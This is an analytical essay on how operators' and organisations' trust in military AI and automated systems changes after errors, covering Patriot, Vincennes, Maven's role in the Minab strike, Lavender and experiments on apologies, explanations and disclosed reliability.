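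When the Army tested the new software and the headquarters team in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and dropped or confused tracks led them into the same errors as in Iraq. Hawley's team had warned beforehand that the test crews were not ready, so the results may understate what a well-prepared unit could do. But in 2017 he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. By then everyone involved knew that Patriot could mistake a friend for an enemy, but operators could not work out from that alone which label on the screen was wrong.

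### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter. Kahn and colleagues present the case as the reverse of automation bias. They write, citing an earlier paper by Kahn, that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

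The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only the narrower claim that the system held accurate data from which a person could have worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner, not that a label on the screen identified it as one. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and answering IFF queries in a mode that civilian aircraft use, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and had answered in a military mode.

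This difference affects what kind of error this was, because people can reject a system's advice only if they know what it is. If Aegis had labelled the track an airliner and the captain had overruled it, the case would resemble algorithm aversion. But a captain who hears that an aircraft is descending has no reason to think he is contradicting his equipment, and may well believe he is relying on it. In the investigation's account, the crew already expected an attack because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and they interpreted what they saw and heard accordingly. The account does not begin with a trust violation, in which an earlier failure by Aegis turned the crew against it.

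More distrust of the software might have saved the F/A-18, but it would not have saved Flight 655. In both cases, the track data contradicted what the crew believed. The supposed missile's speed was one tab away on Patriot's display, and Aegis was recording the airliner's rising altitude. An operator who had time to check those numbers before firing, and was in the habit of doing so, could have caught either mistake without first deciding how far to trust the system.

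## What followed errors by AI used for targeting and intelligence?

The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews had data on their own equipment that contradicted what they believed. People who read an intelligence report or approve a list of targets are further from the evidence. They usually have hours or days to decide, but they may have a thousand targets to approve or no way to tell how a report's author reached a conclusion.

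Three recent cases involve targeting or intelligence decisions: a false report about a Chinese ship, a US strike on an Iranian school, and Israel's use of the Lavender system. Most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Nobody measured the users' trust, so the cases are better evidence of what organisations did than of what individual operators thought.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

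In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on 18 September that this was false, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relayed the story.

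The account relies entirely on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* relays that a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

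The first use of AI produced the error, and the second obscured its source. According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. They apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they had no reason to ask how well it could read a manifest. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, who said that bad intelligence officers have always neglected to say where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

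Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst well if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but it fits the report's readers less well because they thought they were relying on a colleague.

It is less clear how officials caught the error. According to Ynet, they decided shortly before the operation to examine the report more closely, and then discovered how the analyst had prepared it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says only that the plan went ahead until officials found out that AI had generated the report. If Ynet's version is right, someone doubted the claim itself, but if officials first learned that AI had written the report, that may have prompted the doubt. Keating writes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how officials made the discovery.

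CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Some later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says the supposed components were going to Iran, but The Straits Times reports that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

Experts quoted in CNN's story said that parts of the government used different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there was no single standard for verifying the output. They spoke months after the incident, so it had apparently not led to a government-wide standard by September. The analyst's own command may have changed its practice without announcing it.

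Readers who hear about the error cannot adjust their trust properly if they cannot tell which reports were written with AI. Suppose a command receives 1,000 reports, 100 of which depend on a chatbot's unchecked answers. If 30% of those 100 and 5% of the other 900 are wrong, the command has 75 wrong reports. A reader who cannot tell the two kinds apart should expect any report to have a 7.5% chance of being wrong, which is slightly too high for the 900 and far too low for the 100 that depend on the chatbot.

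### Maven's part in the Minab strike

The second case involves the Maven Smart System, a much larger system made by the US company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times as many as was possible before Maven.

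One of the sites hit that day, 28 February 2026, was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. Estimates of total deaths range from just over 150 to more than 170, the figure given in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The most detailed account of the strike is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still had not released the inquiry's findings as of 26 November. The claims about the strike therefore have very different kinds of support.

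| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base by 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| The incident "correlated" with a US attack | Testimony by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command |
| An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019, but the main targeting database never received the information | Unnamed officials |
| Maven's users received the site as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
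| Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| No evidence shows that Maven's software was at fault | A Palantir spokesperson |

On this account, the error was years old when it reached Maven. The site was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the database still listed it as a Guard facility. The analyst who noticed the changes recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff then loaded the old classification into Maven with other possible targets.

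People then reviewed the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the process included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. The reviewers all seem to have inherited the same wrong premise, so their agreement was weak evidence, like the agreement between Patriot batteries that ran the same software.

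They were also short of time. Officials said that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that much of this work now took minutes in Maven. More than 1,000 potential targets needed approval within days. A reviewer could easily have checked any one of them against recent satellite images, but probably not all of them. Each approval was therefore a time-critical decision, even without a deadline measured in seconds.

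Earlier reporting in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and maintain target lists long before a war, and said AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like the school. Albergotti suggests that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new images. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the Maven tools that run on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

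These accounts can be reconciled, despite their headlines. Analysts could have left the error in the database, and Maven could then have helped make the mislabeled site a first-day target. The accounts still differ on whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A slower process would have given someone more time to check the label, but it had gone uncorrected for years before anyone used Maven to plan this attack.

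In October, retired US general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. That may well be true, but it reveals little about Maven's influence, because a person who trusts the classification will approve the target.

### What did the staff expect of Maven?

Some Central Command staff thought Maven would warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though officials could not say why. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

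If so, Maven could have worked as designed and still violated these staff members' trust once they learned what had happened. Others who knew its limits would have seen only a bad database entry. Before the strike, the mistaken expectation made omission errors likely, because staff would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

This mistake can be serious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets depend on outdated records. If software flagged nine of these and raised no false alarms, one of the 991 unflagged targets would be wrong. If it flagged none, 10 of the 1,000 would be wrong. An officer who assumes the software catches nine when it catches none underestimates the risk about tenfold.

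The Pentagon had also built up teams to reduce harm to civilians, under a strategy that began in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. The sources did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

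### Did use of Maven fall after Minab?

Central Command kept using Maven but changed it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of 22 September, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

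One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they catch or miss, so users still cannot tell how far to trust a target that has not been flagged. The upgrades do some of what staff had wrongly expected Maven to do before, which could reduce errors but also encourage staff to look less closely themselves. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, where the Minab error originated.

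Meanwhile, use of Maven grew. A Pentagon official put the number of users in September at more than 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That month, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* relays that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, after previously allowing only selected units to use it. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) gives the Pentagon's 2027 allocation for Maven as $2.3 billion.

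The number of strikes is a less useful guide to trust in Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 340 a day, compared with more than 1,000 on the first day. This slowdown does not show that anyone had lost trust in Maven, because planners had wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

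At a smaller scale, some users did abandon tools built in Maven. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an interview with the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Specialists there built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war, and about half were still in use months later. One summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. The official did not say why the other half fell out of use. Prototypes built in a day may no longer have been needed, so this is not good evidence that users abandoned tools because of errors.

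The Pentagon also removed one part of Maven, but over a dispute about control. According to Il Foglio, Anthropic objected that military use of its models had breached its rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Administration officials accused the company of endangering an operation in Venezuela by triggering the model's safeguards. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and later replaced it with OpenAI. In the terms used earlier, officials reacted more strongly to a supposed violation of purpose than to one of performance, because they dropped a supplier whose limits they objected to while expanding a system involved in a deadly mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model is much easier to replace than Maven.

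This growth is good evidence that the organisation continued to rely on Maven, but it shows very little about what individual operators think of it. The figures don't record what targeting staff now do when Maven recommends a site, and senior officials can buy more licences whether the people who use them double-check every target or have stopped doing so.

### Lavender and an accepted error rate

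Israel's Lavender system raises a different problem because its users reportedly knew about its errors in advance. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* described the system, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The army reportedly approved it for wide use early in the war, after checking a sample of its results by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. Some officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating summarises the magazine as claiming that personnel served as a "rubber stamp" for the system.

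The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Hurried officers can skip an independent examination that a directive requires, so the rule could have existed and the officers' testimony could still be true. The two sides disagree more directly about whether Lavender scored people or only organised information about them, and outsiders cannot settle that without access to the system.

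Legal scholars have taken the reports seriously but have not been able to verify them. Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the reported Israeli systems as a case study in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that software presented as mere support increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They consider what would follow if the reports are right, and do not independently confirm the 10% figure or the 20-second checks.

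If the officers' account is accurate, the check could have removed very few errors, and it would have left the decision almost entirely to the system while looking like human control. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. A check that only confirms that each target is male removes the 10 women and leaves 90 errors among 990 people, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.1%.

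Officers who expected one in ten targets to be wrong would not have seen a single error as a trust violation. Only a higher error rate would have violated their trust, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target is unlikely to notice one. The initial sample could also become a poor guide to the error rate if people changed phones or addresses as the war went on.

The claim of routine approval fits poorly with the later experiments, in which Israeli personnel were averse to a targeting system's advice, though those experiments were not conducted under wartime pressure.

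### Drones that units stopped using

A unit can abandon a weapon more easily than a command can abandon the software it depends on for planning. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that soldiers in Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had stopped using Altius drones in 2024. These drones, made by the US company Anduril, are loitering munitions, which fly over an area before diving on a target. People familiar with the matter said the drones had crashed and failed to hit their targets.

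The soldiers' rejection of the drones is a clear case of disuse, or was justified if the drones were as bad as the soldiers thought. It is weaker evidence of lost trust in AI, because mechanical faults or jamming can also make a drone crash or miss. The soldiers could also see the failures and had other drones to fly.

In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed a drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, according to the Air Force Times version of the article. The companies build this precaution into their products, and it does not show that any unit abandoned automatic guidance after a failure.

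### Why would an organisation keep using the system?

A commander who believes that Maven makes fewer errors per target than staff working by hand has a good argument for continuing to use it, but Maven also increases the number of targets. Suppose that staff can prepare 100 targets a day by hand and get 2% wrong, or 1,000 with software and get 1% wrong. The software halves the error rate but raises the number of wrong strikes from two a day to ten. Supporters' claim that the new process is more accurate and critics' claim that it harms more civilians can therefore both be true.

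The tempo then becomes a reason to keep the system, since people cannot sustain that tempo without it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. An organisation that measures success by targets struck will see giving up the software as a large loss and may notice little gain. It may even accept software that is less accurate than people. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they concern image recognition, which was not the reported problem at Minab.

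An AI system is even harder to stop using when there is no substitute. If Maven has replaced up to ten other systems, a command that lost trust in it could not easily return to them, and its staff may be out of practice with the older methods. The SBU's soldiers could switch to another drone, but Central Command would have had to rebuild its planning process in the middle of a war. It is easier to keep the system and add checks, as Central Command did.

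Errors also become known more slowly than successes. A command can count the targets it has hit by the end of the day, but finding out who was in the buildings takes much longer. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had struck the school, according to Bloomberg's sources, yet most of Maven's users have had no official findings to learn from. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report of further delay. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. The Pentagon had cut most of its staff who specialised in civilian harm.

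Because of this imbalance, a single disaster can leave trust almost unchanged. Suppose the operator in the worked example of Guo and Yang's formula, who has totals of 8 good experiences and 2 bad ones, now counts each of 1,000 strikes as a success. Trust rises to 0.998, and one failure with a weight of 4 lowers it only to 0.994. Such a small drop would be reasonable if someone had verified the other 999 strikes, but if nobody has, the operator has counted explosions as correct identifications.

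An organisation's explanation of the error also matters. Palantir attributes it to the data, and Albergotti's sources blame the analysts. Both explanations may be correct, and both leave trust in the software largely intact. If the data was at fault, continuing as before is justified only if someone corrects it. A target list with one wrong entry from the last decade may well have others, and Maven's users will keep receiving any others until analysts update the database.

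Responsibility can also be spread so widely that no part of the process seems to need replacing. The people who maintain the database can say that reviewers should have looked at recent images, the reviewers can say that the classification seemed certain, and the company can say that it never promised to check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Yet human approval gives an organisation a person to blame, which makes it easier to leave the system unchanged.

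Military organisations sometimes restrict a system after it makes errors. Following the second Patriot shooting in 2003, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without permission. This took a single order, the victims were American and British aircrew, and the error threatened every other coalition aircraft in the area. The victims at Minab were foreign civilians, and withdrawing Maven would have slowed a campaign commanders were trying to speed up.

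## What restores appropriate reliance after a violation?

After the Minab strike, Central Command kept Maven and added checks to it. After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. Neither measure shows an operator how far to trust the next warning. Remedies that might do so range from an apology that takes seconds to retesting that takes months.

Any remedy should aim to calibrate trust to the system's reliability, because restoring trust in a system that is still faulty does harm. In the jamming example, an apology that persuaded a hurried operator to keep using the system would have helped after one wrong label but done harm after two in a row. Scores on a trust questionnaire might rise by the same amount in both cases.

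### Wrong advice in a simulated house search

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on soldiers. It reports the same online experiment with 64 civilians aged 18 to 30 and 65 Dutch military personnel, all men, aged 20 to 49. Participants watched first-person videos of someone searching two abandoned houses. A small drone flew ahead, and at the start of each of the three floors a computerised voice reported danger or no danger and gave matching advice.

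On the first floor, the drone gave a correct warning. On the second, it reported the way was clear, but the searcher ran into either a thief, who fled, or a smoking bomb, which did not explode. On the third, it again reported the way was clear. Participants rated their trust in the drone before the error, just after it, and after the third piece of advice but before they knew whether it was right.

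The drone stated its certainty with each piece of advice (80%, 70% and 75%) in one house but not in the other. After the error, half the participants heard nothing. The other half heard an apology that attributed the error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and ended with "I am sorry this put you in danger".

| Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 6 | Civilians | Military personnel |
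|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| Just after the error | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the third piece of advice | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Share of the lost trust regained | 33% | 49% |

Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 after the apology and by 0.34 without one, so the apology explains about 0.46 of the increase. The apology group ended 0.74 higher than the other group partly because it was already 0.29 higher before the apology, probably by chance. Among military personnel, the apology had no significant effect.

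Average trust was higher in both groups for the drone that stated its certainty, by 0.26 among civilians and 0.19 among military personnel. Among civilians, the statement made no difference before the error but left trust 0.43 higher just after it. Among military personnel, the statement did not significantly reduce the loss of trust after the error.

Kox and colleagues suggest that the apology may not have suited military culture. Some military participants said afterwards that colleagues admit they were wrong or misjudged a situation, but seldom say "I am sorry". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish that apologies work on civilians and fail on soldiers. The researchers analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the apology's effect differed between them. With only about 30 people in each apology condition, the same true effect could easily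 be statistically significant in one group and not the other. The groups also differed in age and sex.

The video study also measured only what people said. The searcher in the video followed the drone's advice whatever the participant thought of it. In her dissertation, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) acknowledges that participants in her experiments could not disobey, and that without a fixed reliability rate she could not tell whether any remedy improved calibration. She and her colleagues later let people in a virtual maze ignore a drone's advice, but technical problems and unexpectedly low compliance left them with too little valid data.

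### Apologies

An apology acknowledges a mistake and implies an effort not to repeat it. *Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the strategies that research on human relationships has found effective. An apology takes only a few seconds to hear, but the system first has to detect its error. Kox observes that a machine able to recognise such failures would probably not make them. In her experiments, the researchers had planned both the error and the apology. An air-defence system that has labelled a friendly aircraft hostile cannot apologise in time unless another sensor or a person corrects it.

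An earlier experiment, *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), tested regret and explanation separately and together. In it, 66 people, most of them students, played a military game in which a robot told them when to take shelter. The robot failed to detect an enemy, then admitted that its advice had been wrong. In three of the four groups, it also said it was "really sorry", explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, or did both. The fourth group heard only the admission. Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 4.44. The rise was clearly significant only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation, and borderline in the group that heard regret alone.

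The groups that later heard an expression of regret had already lost more trust than the others, although every group had experienced the same error. Ratings that are unusually low by chance tend to rise again on their own, so some of the recovery in these groups may not have come from the apology. The group that heard neither regret nor an explanation also finished with more trust than the group that heard both. These results are therefore weak evidence for apologising.

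Neither regret nor explanation affected how likely participants said they were to follow each piece of advice. Their average rating for taking shelter when told to fell from 5.85 before the error to 4.43 after it, though the exact figures need caution because the paper describes a six-point scale but reports an average of 6.09 for the second piece of advice. The robot had missed an enemy, which gave people reason to doubt its silence but little reason to doubt its warnings. A remedy for this violation should therefore have preserved their readiness to take shelter, but the apology failed to do so.

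The timing of an apology may matter too. Kox and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot's apology worked only if people heard it when they next had to decide whether to trust the robot, not straight after the error. In an air battle, the crew may have the least time to listen at that moment. In the 2021 experiment, however, trust recovered after a prompt apology.

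Apologies probably lose their effect if the errors continue. Kox notes that people find an apology ineffective when the machine's behaviour does not change. In an experiment Esterwood and Robert published in 2023, a robot repeatedly violated people's trust, and none of the four verbal strategies tested fully restored its perceived trustworthiness.

### Explanations of the cause

An explanation can help operators limit their distrust to the conditions that caused the error. A crew that knows jamming caused most of the software's wrong labels can keep using it when there is no jamming. Reading the explanation may take seconds, but investigators may need days or months to find the cause.

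In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to two causes of a trust violation. Forty-four students followed a guide, either a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot, on two simulated reconnaissance missions. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that it had chosen the quickest route because time was short.

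| Average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

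Students responded the same way to the human and the robot. When they learned from the explanation that the guide had knowingly put them at risk, they thought the guide less benevolent than they had just after the explosion. This is a failure if the aim is to restore trust, but it may have improved calibration, because the students learned something true about the guide's priorities. The explanation did not significantly affect their stated willingness to take the same guide on another mission.

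The response to the weak sensor is more worrying because students' opinion of the guide's ability rose even though nobody had replaced the sensor. The guide was as likely as before to miss the next explosive. Some students wrote that the sensor was to blame rather than the guide, although the sensor was part of the guide. Part of the rise may have come from walking on without another explosion, since trust in the house search recovered somewhat even without an apology. The researchers could not separate these influences because every student heard an explanation.

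Dzindolet's students likewise relied more on an aid once they knew why it might err, even when their trust was unwarranted. An explanation can also have the opposite effect. In the 2021 game, the robot's explanation reassured some participants but made others uneasy because they learned that it was working at the limit of its abilities.

An explanation may help more if it comes before people notice a problem. In another experiment in Kox's dissertation, a robot departed from the agreed plan. Participants who received regular updates about its actions kept trusting it, while those who received few lost trust. In the Israeli experiments, explanations also reduced aversion to a targeting system that had made no earlier error.

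Language models can instantly produce a fluent explanation of an error, but that explanation may be inaccurate. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment gave short explanations for its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Operators should therefore not accept a model's explanation of its own mistake until someone has checked it against logs or tests.

### Stated confidence

An operator who sees a confidence figure is better prepared for an error before it happens. If a system reports a clear route with 70% certainty, the operator should expect about three such reports in ten to be wrong, so one wrong report is less surprising. Reading a figure already on the display takes about a second.

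The civilians in the house search responded as this reasoning predicts only after the error. Before it, they trusted the drone equally in both houses, although in one it had just reported a 20% chance of being wrong. They may have taken the figure as a sign of honesty and paid little attention to the size of the risk. The researchers also scripted the percentages rather than basing them on any record of the drone's accuracy.

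In a 2013 automated-driving experiment by Helldin and colleagues, cited by Kox and colleagues, drivers who could see the car's level of uncertainty spent more time on other tasks, yet took over faster when they needed to. This behaviour is closer to calibration than a higher trust rating is, because the drivers relied on the car when it could handle the driving and intervened when it could not.

A confidence figure is useful only if the system is right about as often as the figure implies. A system may report 95% certainty about a vehicle that looks nothing like those in its training images, and an operator who trusts that figure will be at greater risk of error than one who never saw it. Designers therefore need to test the figures under jamming, in bad weather, and with unfamiliar targets.

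### Disclosing measured reliability

Disclosing a system's record over many cases means operators do not have to judge it by its last error. Canadian researchers tested this with rifle-mounted combat identification aids, which show "unknown" when no friendly transponder responds to their query.

Suppose a soldier sees no civilians, half the figures are friendly and half are hostile, and 10% of friendly transponders fail. Out of 1,000 figures, 550 appear as "unknown", and 500 of these (91%) are hostile. If 40% of transponders fail, 700 figures appear as "unknown" and only 71% of them are hostile. A soldier who needs to be 90% sure before firing could act on an "unknown" at the 10% failure rate but should look again at 40%, even though the display is the same.

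In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people identify targets in a simulation, with and without an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance through response bias, a person's readiness to call a target hostile regardless of skill at telling targets apart. A person who relies on the aid appropriately should be readier to call a target hostile when the aid labels it "unknown" if the aid is more reliable. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

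Trust in the aid's answers was correlated with both belief in its reliability and reliance on it, but belief and reliance were not correlated with each other. A soldier might therefore repeat the official reliability figure and still not use it. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli and colleagues (2011) studied how to display reliability that changes during a task, and found that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately.

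However, disclosure does not always improve decisions. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Justin Hollands described related work on a biased automated target detector. People who knew about the bias identified targets more in line with it, which helps only if the bias suits the situation. Whatever the bias, people detected targets much better with the aid than without it.

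These experiments compared levels of reliability and did not isolate what people did after a particular error, but they do suggest how to respond to one. If tests show that "unknown" means hostile 91% of the time, a soldier who learns that one "unknown" was friendly should not be surprised. But that percentage applies to the conditions in which the testers measured it. If four out of five targets in an area are friendly, the same aid with the same 10% transponder failure rate gives an "unknown" that means hostile only 71% of the time. Soldiers need a percentage for their own area, and staff take hours or days to compile a new one because somebody has to establish what each target really was.

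### Practice with failures

Practice can teach operators what a failure looks like and how to respond. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study measured behaviour, but its participants had more freedom to check the aid than a crew facing a missile would have.

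Research on shooting decisions has been slower to produce results. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2008), a research agenda from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, proposed training soldiers to resist false expectations when anxious and tired, but did not test any such training. The US Army began rehearsing incidents like those of 2003 with Patriot crews, but crews in tests continued to make similar mistakes.

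Trainees get little practice at handling rare errors when those errors appear at their true rate. If software mislabels 1% of tracks, a trainee who sees 200 tracks will meet two errors on average and has a 13% chance of meeting none. Instructors can put 20 errors into the same session, but trainees may then conclude that the software is wrong 10% of the time. Instructors who do this should therefore tell trainees the true error rate.

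Practice can also change when an operator should stop relying on a system. In the jamming example, the system's expected reliability after one error is 74%. If training raises the operator's own accuracy under time pressure from 70% to 80%, the operator should decide alone after the first error instead of waiting for a second. An instructor who measured only trust in the system would miss this benefit.

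### Correction and retesting

Correcting the fault is the only one of these remedies that makes the system more trustworthy. After a correction, operators should give less weight to the old errors, but they need evidence that the correction worked. Suppose a system mislabels 5% of hovering helicopters and engineers say they have fixed it. If the fix did nothing, the system would still label 20 hovering helicopters in a row correctly 36% of the time. Testers would need 59 correct labels in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

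The tests also have to reproduce the conditions that caused the original errors, and include other targets in case the correction caused new errors. A software change may take days, but collecting enough realistic cases can take weeks or months. The system's users should then see the results, but nobody has published results for the new checks in Maven.

As in the simulated plant, operators who switched to manual control after the error will not see the corrected system work. Crews could watch the retest, or run the corrected software alongside their manual decisions without giving it control. Either would let them see it succeed before they had to depend on it again.

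### What fits into the available time?

| When | What people can do | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Within the engagement (seconds to minutes) | Use a confidence figure, hear an apology or a short explanation, follow a fallback rule | Tested figures, a second source that can reveal the error, practice with the rule |
| Between missions (hours to days) | Explain the cause, update the reliability figures, rehearse the failure, restrict a faulty function | Recorded data and known outcomes |
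| Before deployment or return to service (weeks or months) | Measure reliability in different conditions, train with failures, correct the fault and retest | Realistic test cases and representative crews |

A familiar signal does not necessarily slow an operator down. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, an infantry experiment, adding an identification system to a rifle caused no practical increase in average reaction time. A new explanation takes more effort to process, which may be why a more transparent display did not make up for the shorter deadline in Tatasciore and Loft's study.

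When there is the least time to decide, crews would do better to work out their response in advance. With the figures in the jamming example, staff could calculate before the raid that operators should stop using the labels after two consecutive errors. Operators would then need to remember only that rule. The rule would need revising after any report of jammers in the area, and it would be useless if operators did not find out when labels were wrong.

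When a mission ends, the priority should be to find the cause of the violation and decide whether the fault is still present. If it is, commanders can restrict the function that failed and leave the rest in use. An apology may improve relations between a unit and its supplier, but it does not help the next crew decide which labels to check.

### Do these remedies raise trust that the system has not earned?

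Apologies and explanations may raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. Thompson divides influences on trust into rational, affective and normative ones, and argues that only the rational ones depend directly on how trustworthy an AI is. He calls trust raised through feelings or social norms unjustified. An expression of regret appeals to feelings, and rewording it to suit military customs, as the Dutch results might suggest, would make it more persuasive without improving the drone's ability to find bombs.

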